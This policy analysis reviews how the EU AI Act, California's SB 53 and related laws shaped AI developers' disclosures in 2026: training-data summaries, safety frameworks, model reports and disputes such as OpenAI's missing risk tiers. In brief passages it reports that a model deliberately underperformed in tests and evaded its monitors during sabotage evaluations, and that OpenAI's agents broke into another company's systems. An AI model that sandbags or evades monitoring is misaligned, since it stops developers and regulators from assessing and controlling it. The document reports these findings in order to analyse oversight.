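Apart from this explanation, Meta has the same duties as if it had signed. It must publish training-data summaries, keep documentation, have a copyright policy and, for any model with systemic risk, notify the European Commission and do the testing and risk reduction that Article 55 requires. It must also tell the AI Office what measures it has taken. The Commission warns that non-signers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the office will know less about how they comply.

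#### Was refusing a lawful choice or a way around oversight?

Refusing to sign was lawful. The act only allows the AI Office to invite providers to adhere to a code, and it provides a separate route for those who decline. Even the experts who wrote the safety chapter describe it as "a way of complying", in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. This is reasonable because elected legislators passed the act, while appointed experts drafted the code. A company that thinks the experts went too far should be able to be judged against the act alone. If no company could safely refuse the code, it would in effect be a law that the legislature had not passed.

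The case against Meta's refusal to sign is that it makes the company's disclosures harder for the AI Office to assess. Signatories with systemic-risk models promise the office the same set of documents at the same point in a model's life, so its staff can compare companies and notice what is missing. A company outside the code writes its own explanation in its own format, which takes more work to read, and the office is small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

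The office is supposed to request more information from non-signers to make up for what they don't volunteer, but until August 2026 it could only engage with providers informally, according to Lawfare. For a year, a provider's refusal to sign could leave the office with less information and no stronger way to get it.

Neither Meta nor the AI Office has published what Meta sent to the regulator, so it is unclear whether the regulator lost anything when Meta refused to sign. General measures of openness don't settle the question. Meta's score in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues fell by half between 2024 and 2025, but the score of Mistral, which signed, fell by more than two-thirds. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on average, mostly because they disclosed more about areas such as usage policies.

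### Training-data summaries

The training-data summary is the only document that both signers and non-signers must publish, so outsiders can use it to compare them. It is also easy to produce. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is about six pages long. Providers give the size of the data in broad bands, list large public datasets, describe what they scraped from the web, and state whether they used licensed data, user data or AI-generated data.

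The most revealing entry should be the list of the top 10% of web domains that a provider crawled. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had not made clear whether this meant the top 10% overall or for each type of content, and that this vagueness could encourage companies to disclose less.

A provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should be clearly visible on the provider's website and indicate which models it covers.

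In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively for public summaries of training content and found five by 12 January 2026, five months into the new regime. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. Two of the three had signed the whole code. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, listed general categories of training data such as user data and "AI-generated synthetic data".

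The researchers presume that the companies were exploiting the gap between the duty and the power to enforce it. They may be right, but the companies also had a possible legal defence. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models fell under the immediate duty. If a new release counts as a version of a model from before August 2025, its summary might not be due until 2027. The difficulty of producing a summary is a less convincing excuse, because Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, which have far less money than Google, had both published good ones by then.

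The number of public summaries rose sharply as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College Dublin research group where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August 2026. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) estimated that another 20 models needed a summary and didn't have one. A later, undated count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries found and 46 missing.

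| Count | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Found as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No estimate | Unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | About 20 | About 66% |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 46 | About 63% |

These percentages are not filing rates, because they count summaries published months late the same as those published on time. They also mix units, because one summary can cover a whole family of models, while the researchers count missing summaries model by model. Some of the summaries found are for older models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1, that didn't need one yet. The denominator depends on the researchers' own judgement about which models the law covers. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset built from the summaries, notes that there is no single registry of them, so anyone counting has to search each company's website.

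The summaries are harder to find than they should be. The researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Some of the summaries counted as missing may therefore exist where nobody has looked.

Even so, the timing of the growth from 5 to 39 fits the view that the duty alone achieved little. The duty was the same in January as in August, but by August the Commission was about to gain the power to impose fines. The number of models had also grown, and companies may have needed time to prepare.

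#### Did signing make a difference?

Signing the code did not guarantee that a company would publish the summary, and apparently made little difference. All 46 models on the later list of missing summaries, including 14 from Google, come from companies that signed the code in full. This does not show that signatories comply less than others, because the list leaves out obvious candidates. For example, it has no model from Alibaba, although the lab's August post named Alibaba among the Chinese companies with recent releases and no summary that the lab could find.

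Meta published its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, the model it released on 8 April 2026. Meta last updated the summary on 8 July and labelled it version 2. The AI Accountability Lab could not find a version 1, so it isn't clear whether Meta had published a summary when the model came out. Meta's summary for a second model, Muse Image, is dated 6 July 2026, one day before the model went on the European market.

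The Muse Spark summary follows the template but discloses very little. Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces into which developers split data) for each of text, audio, and images and video, and uses the same sentence to describe each. It says it trained the model on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, people's conversations with its AI, and synthetic data. Where the template requires the main domains crawled, Meta refers readers to a page about its web crawlers. Meta also states in the summary that it has not signed the code of practice.

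AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave this document a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic, a full signatory, got the same two grades for most of its Claude models. OpenAI got a C+ and a D+, and xAI's Grok 4.5 got two Cs. The top marks went to small open developers such as Pleias, a signatory, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which is not on the list of signatories. The grades seem to depend much more on whether a company wants to keep its training data secret than on whether it signed.

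The grades come from a 242-item checklist that measures how clear and complete a summary is, and how useful it would be to people such as copyright holders. They are the researchers' opinion, not a legal finding. Some defects are clear without a grade. In August the lab reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, hadn't said which of its dated versions they used, so a publisher couldn't check whether its pages were included.

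Outsiders also can't easily check the statements that companies do make. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so questioning the model won't reliably reveal what it learned from. Testing for omissions is harder still, because the tester has to guess what to look for. Confirming a company's summary requires access to the training data, so that job falls to the AI Office.

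### What the AI Office received

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office reports that most of the relevant providers signed the code and are implementing it. It also reports that it has received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them.

These dialogues cover how a provider assesses and reduces systemic risks. The office uses them to judge compliance, clear up questions and get companies to improve their practices, and calls them its "first tool of choice". They differ from the act's "structured dialogues", which the office may open before it formally demands access to a model or orders corrective measures. A technical compliance dialogue can happen at any time and doesn't have to lead to a decision. The office planned to continue and perhaps intensify these dialogues after August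 2026, and to use its formal powers where dialogue wasn't enough.

People on the providers' side describe the year in similar terms. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, calls the supervision "very cooperative". He dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, that the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission. Both have an interest in good relations with the regulator, but nobody seems to dispute their description.

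Cooperation may well have achieved more than confrontation would have, especially while the office had no enforcement powers. Engineers may also speak more freely about a weakness in their safeguards if the conversation isn't the start of a case against their employer. But the public account includes no results that anyone could check. The office doesn't give the number of dialogues, name the companies that took part, or describe any safeguard that a company changed as a result.

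The act's confidentiality rules, which cover whatever the authorities obtain from providers under Articles 53 and 55, partly explain this silence. But the AI Office has also not disclosed facts that would reveal no trade secrets, such as how many notifications of systemic-risk models it received in the first year and how many arrived on time. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta ever sent a gap analysis, or whether the signatories' model reports contained anything that their public system cards didn't.

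## State laws in the United States: what developers published and filed

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the only one of the three state laws in force that year. Developers have published safety frameworks and model reports under it, but very few people can see what they filed with the state. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing on 10 August, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Bauer-Kahan chairs the state Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection.

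Her remark suggests that legislators still knew little after seven months, though it isn't evidence that companies were breaking the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) expressly allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature. It has no such provision for the summaries of internal-use risk, so the committee chair may know no more about those than the public does.

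### Who has to comply

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that SB 53 covers between five and eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also puts the law's threshold of 10^26 operations several orders of magnitude above any current training run. The two claims can hardly both be right, because SB 53 would cover nobody if no company had started training such a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave a more plausible account in October 2025. It cited outside analysts' estimates that a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had passed the threshold, and it expected other major developers to follow soon.

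A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the compute threshold, and if its revenue is high enough, it must also publish a framework. But it must publish a model report only for models that pass the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment warned that more efficient training could produce more capable models with less compute, and a company could release one of those without having to publish a report under California's law. So if a powerful new model has no report, the developer may not have been required to publish one.

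### The framework a company must follow

A large developer must write a framework that covers ten topics, publish it prominently on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The publishing requirement changed little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that already had such policies in December 2025, before the law applied. The bigger change was that a large developer could now be penalized for breaking its own policy.

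Two leading developers responded by writing a separate document for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

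This split lets a company keep its more ambitious promises outside the law's scope. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it dropped the best-known commitment in its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. It did so openly, publishing a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. But SB 53 gave California no authority over the change, because the pledge wasn't in the document Anthropic had designated for compliance.

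Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticises Anthropic's legal framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, because the framework sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and has accused several of them of breaking their own rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

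SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could therefore still break the law, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

### Changing the framework

SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and a justification. The company doesn't have to list what it changed or keep the old version online.

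In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by different developers and checked whether a reader could learn of each material change from the company's changelog or announcement alone. Under a strict standard, the company had to show which commitment, or kind of commitment, had changed and in which direction, and 64% of the changes failed. Under a lenient standard, the company only had to mention the kind of commitment involved, and 30% still failed. Companies were more likely to omit a change that weakened a commitment (70% on the strict standard) than one that strengthened it (52%).

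An AI model did most of the initial coding, and Zhu settled the doubtful cases without a second human coder. Repeat runs of the model largely agreed, but they agreed less on whether a company had announced a change than on whether the change was material. The sample includes revisions from before 2026, so 64% is not a rate of lawbreaking. A company could probably comply by justifying a revision in general terms, even if it left most of the individual changes unmentioned. Zhu therefore recommends requiring companies to list each change.

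Anthropic's changelog describes four versions of its compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the first three from its website. Without them, readers can't check the changes it reports. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which would seem to violate SB 53 if any of them was material and came after the law took effect.

The table covers the companies most likely to owe a framework.

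| Developer | Framework and date | Gaps found or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025; four versions by July 2026 | Earlier versions withdrawn (Zhu). Alleged: no binding safeguards attached to risk tiers (Gallagher) |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026; Preparedness Framework since December 2023 | Alleged: missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and no risk tiers in three later model reports (Midas Project) |
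| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, first published May 2024; four versions | Alleged: no new report for a much-improved Deep Think (Gallagher) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, first published February 2025; two versions | Weakened its pledge to pause (Future of Life Institute), which SB 53 allows |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), dated February; first version February 2025 | No specific allegation |
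| xAI | Draft February 2025, fuller version August 2025; five versions | No account of any revision (Zhu) |
| Amazon and Nvidia | Both published by December 2025 (METR) | Unclear whether either has trained a model above the threshold |

All of these companies had a framework of some kind online before 1 January 2026, so none clearly failed to publish one. It is harder to tell whether each document covered all ten topics on that date. Several companies wrote theirs before the list existed, and early frameworks contained little about one of the topics, the risk from a company's internal use of its own models. The act does not specify how fully a company must cover each topic, and Ziosi and colleagues count this among the choices California still has to make.

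### Model reports

A developer must publish its model report before or when it deploys the model. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or test it. A company does not have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is.

Besides the product details that smaller developers publish, large developers' reports must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. Large developers may include this information in a longer document such as a system card, and usually do. OpenAI, for example, published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model.

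The timing of disclosures is easy to check when a company announces a new model and harder when it upgrades an old one. On 12 February 2026, Google released an improved version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked where the new risk evaluations were. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further safety tests had supported the decision to release it.

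The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a model card for it. Gallagher infers that the improved Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean that the public had used the model for seven days without a report. The timing fits this inference, but Google gave a different explanation, and nobody outside the company can verify which is correct. Even if Gallagher is right, SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and Google's own framework describes how the company decides which modifications are substantial.

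### Confidential filings

Developers send their confidential filings through an online portal, which the public can also use to report an incident. The Cal OES web page that links to the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't show how many filings have arrived.

The regular filing that large developers must send Cal OES is a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, due every three months unless they set another schedule. The requirement covers internal use because a company might run a new model for months as a coding agent on its own systems before releasing it, and the model could do damage there that customers would never see. The act doesn't say how often a company must make these assessments, so a company that rarely assesses its internal use might argue that it has little to summarise.

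This duty is hard to monitor from outside, as OpenAI's public documents show. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around the company's oversight. It gives no schedule for sending summaries to the state, which is allowed because only Cal OES has to be told the schedule.

If the Brookings estimate of five to eight companies is right and all of them kept to the three-month default, they owed 20 to 32 summaries for 2026. The public can't calculate what share was filed unless Cal OES chooses to publish how many it received. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and its annual reports don't have to count them.

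There may be good reasons to keep the contents secret. An honest account of how a model could evade its developer's monitoring might help someone exploit the same weakness, and companies may be more frank if competitors can't read what they write. But neither reason applies to a count alone, which was also true of the earlier federal reports.

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, and reports of them are also confidential. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as California's, and a developer that chose to follow it could then satisfy SB 53 without reporting incidents to the state.

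### Redactions and whistleblowers

A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years but doesn't have to give it to the state. It must explain the redaction, but only as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. Most companies will seldom need to redact anything, because the law requires summaries, and a company can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without marking the omission or giving a reason.

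Employees may be the best source for what a company leaves out of its disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, an assessment that has been roughly accurate so far.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

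Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, except any director or officer the report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that reporting contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

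Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of these channels works. Employees' reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, and a company doesn't have to publish how many internal reports it receives. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals of the reports the office has reviewed, but a low total could mean either that companies are well run or that employees are afraid to report.

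### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The earliest prominent allegation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and had rated it "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A "High" rating means that a model might help cause significant harm through hacking, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework requires safeguards against misalignment at this level, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

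OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and internal expert judgement that the model lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this.

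Critics doubted both parts of that answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, so the case depends partly on what the Preparedness Framework meant. It also depends on whether that document was OpenAI's framework under the act at the time, since the company didn't publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May. If it was, and if the critics read it correctly, OpenAI seems to have broken the law. Good faith wouldn't necessarily be a defense, because the act's good-faith exception covers a company's statements, not its failure to follow its own framework.

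OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by revising the framework before the launch. SB 53 would have let it write its preferred reading into the text, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

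### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, under the new Frontier Governance Framework. The accusation covered the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. None of the three model reports contained a tier in any category.

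OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document shows how its practices correspond to specific legal requirements. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest level, "Critical", for cybersecurity. After the allegation became public on 14 September, OpenAI logged several changes to Astra's system card that month, but none added a tier.

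The framework commits OpenAI to less than Forlini describes. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model. It defines tiers for only three of the four categories because it considers its work on the fourth, harmful manipulation, too exploratory. A missing tier for manipulation is therefore a poor basis for a complaint. Manipulation also isn't one of the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI seems to have included it in the framework to satisfy Europe's code of practice.

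The statute supports a better case against OpenAI than the charge that it promised to publish tiers and didn't, which looks weak. SB 53 requires a company's model report to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework and their results, whatever the company promises in that framework. OpenAI states in the new document that this is its framework for California's law and that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it owed the public a summary of the result, and if it didn't, it needs to explain how it followed the framework.

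The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI only a partial defence. The defence is good for cybersecurity, because the description of "Critical" in Astra's system card closely matches the new framework's Tier 3. Both involve finding unknown flaws and exploiting them in many well-defended systems without human help, so readers learn the result under another name. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI has no equivalent rating to rely on for that risk.

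OpenAI could still argue that it summarised its work on loss of control without using the label, because SB 53 requires summaries rather than tiers. The system card includes relevant findings. OpenAI reports there that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. It also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

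The card doesn't give OpenAI's overall judgement, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra has reached Tier 2 or Tier 3 of the new framework. A Tier 2 model can "reliably" evade detection by several methods, while a Tier 3 model works autonomously for long periods and its developer can't reliably detect or rule out evasion. The loss-of-control allegation is the strongest the Midas Project has made about the tiers, though a court might well find the published test results sufficient.

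OpenAI may also have assigned tiers in a document that the public hasn't seen. Under its framework, OpenAI records its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report" and separately publishes details in system cards. Europe's code requires signatories to send such reports to the AI Office, usually without publishing them in full. An unpublished report wouldn't satisfy California, where the report has to be on the company's website. But it would mean that OpenAI had done the assessment and failed only to publish it, which is less serious than not doing it.

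### xAI's lawsuit over training data

Developers can also challenge a disclosure duty in court. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to block another California law, AB 2013, three days before the law's main deadline. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including the sources of their datasets and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal information. It covers systems released since 2022 by developers of any size, so it applies to far more companies than SB 53.

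xAI argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets without compensation, compel it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and leave it guessing how much detail to provide. Some of this has force. AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets, whereas SB 53 lets companies redact them. A rival might learn something useful from a detailed list of datasets, and the act asks for a "high-level summary" without defining how high the level should be.

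In March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had argued only in general terms and hadn't shown that its own datasets were unusual in a way the law would expose. He also found that xAI was unlikely to succeed on its free-speech and vagueness claims. He did not make a final decision on whether the law is constitutional.

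The suit is consistent with xAI's position in Europe, where it declined the code's chapters on transparency and copyright. Suing is lawful, and it leaves a better public record than posting nothing without explanation, because xAI had to state its objections and the judge had to answer them in writing. The public has learned more from the suit than it has about any company's filings with Cal OES.

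### New York and Illinois

SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. More demanding bills have generally failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the bills that became law were modest and followed existing industry practice. California may still tighten its law. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

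New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, should make it easier for the state to work out the filing rate for internal-use summaries. Its new office will have a list of the large developers that have identified themselves, and developers will need the office's agreement to file on any schedule other than quarterly. The office should therefore know how many summaries each listed developer must file, although the public may not learn how many it receives.

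Most of the Illinois law starts on the same day, but developers there won't need a framework or an independent audit until 1 January 2028. Both states will also require incident reports within 72 hours. The Illinois audit could help resolve disputes like the one over OpenAI's risk tiers, because the auditor will be able to read unredacted records and check whether a company made the assessments its framework calls for.

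## How good the published safety frameworks are

All the companies most likely to need a safety framework under California's SB 53 had published one before the law took effect, but most of these frameworks are weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%.

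A framework can get a low score and still comply with the law, because SB 53 lets developers choose most of the standards in their own frameworks.

### Turning a policy document into a score

The graders came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their benchmark from an earlier paper that three of them had helped to write, which adapts risk management from older industries to frontier AI. From it they derived 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups:

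- risk identification: how the company finds out what could go wrong;
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is too dangerous;
- risk treatment: what safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work;
- risk governance: who makes the decisions, and who can challenge them.

Each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, for example, the graders checked whether the company clearly states the most harm it is willing to accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. They looked for relevant passages and chose a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework never mentions the subject, 50% means it covers the subject with important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly be better. A promise that "we will" do something scores higher than a statement that "we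 may consider" it.

One researcher assigned the initial scores for three of the groups, and another assigned those for governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team published the quotations and reasoning behind each.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
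| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

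The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a young industry can be expected to fall short of it. A more useful comparison is with the best that companies have already written. A framework that copied the best passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score highest on governance (75%), where companies can adopt the risk committees and audits that banks and airlines use, and lowest on risk analysis (39%), where some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

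The 54% figure may make the industry look slightly better than it is. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best passage came from a company outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company that doesn't train the most capable models can promise more because it may never have to keep those promises.

### What the frameworks leave out

Almost no company promises to look for dangers it hasn't already thought of. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this, and the other three scored at most 10%. The frameworks concentrate on a few known categories, such as hacking and biological weapons.

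Companies also say little about how much risk they would accept, and all scored below 25% on this. OpenAI, for instance, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the company's safeguards meet its own standard.

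Safeguards against losing control of a model are weaker still, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do. That may be honest, since nobody has a proven method, but readers can't judge from it whether a company is prepared.

The frameworks do better on procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. Far fewer provide for an independent check on that decision. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having a senior executive dedicated to risk.

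Many of the promises also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic said in its policy it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is a fair concern, but if every company measures itself against the others, they can all use one company's lower standards to justify lowering their own. A reader also can't tell from the framework alone which safeguards to expect.

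### One threshold, written two ways

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company is writing this part of its framework for hacking. It could be vague:

> If a model could give attackers meaningful uplift, we may apply additional safeguards as appropriate.

Or it could write something that an outsider with the right records could check:

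> Before every release, an outside firm will give the model 50 hacking exercises. If the model completes ten or more without human help, we will not release it until the firm has tried 1,000 times to get past the model's safeguards and succeeded fewer than ten times.

Both passages are invented, but the vague one uses phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in real frameworks. The table shows each passage's grades on the study's scale for three of its subjects, weighted equally for simplicity.

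| What a grader looks for | Vague wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable capability threshold | 10%: mentions uplift but not how much | 75%: gives a number but no reason for choosing it |
| A measurable standard for safeguards | 0%: none | 75%: fewer than 1% of attempts may succeed, but again no reason |
| A commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | 0%: none | 50%: stops the release but not further development |
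| Average | 3% | 67% |

Another grader might score some of these a step higher or lower, but the gap would remain. Real frameworks are much closer to the vague wording. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on measurable capability thresholds, and none scored more than 10% on measurable standards for safeguards against misuse.

The checkable wording isn't necessarily safe. If the company changed ten exercises to 45, it would get the same three grades, but it could release a far more dangerous model without testing the safeguards. xAI's framework of December 2025 contained a real threshold that was easy to check but not very reassuring. xAI would accept a model for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Zhu's archive of frameworks shows that in June 2026 xAI replaced the figure with a general statement about acceptable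 risk.

Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025. One of its thresholds had been AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

### Legal sufficiency and quality

Both invented passages would probably satisfy SB 53's duty to publish. But if a company adopted the checkable wording and then released a model that had completed twelve exercises, without testing its safeguards, it would have broken its own framework and could be fined up to $1 million. A company with the vague wording could release the same model without breaking its framework, so SB 53 gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer the vaguer, worse framework.

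A company with a detailed framework can also break the law by failing to follow that framework. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers is about whether the company did what the law and its own framework required.

Legal minimums can also pull standards down. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to it every six months. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft their highest score for describing its governance, 90%, partly because of these reviews. In February 2026 Microsoft changed the interval to at least every twelve months, saying in its changelog that this was to "align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and Europe's code of practice both require a review once a year. This is only one company's revision, so it doesn't establish a trend.

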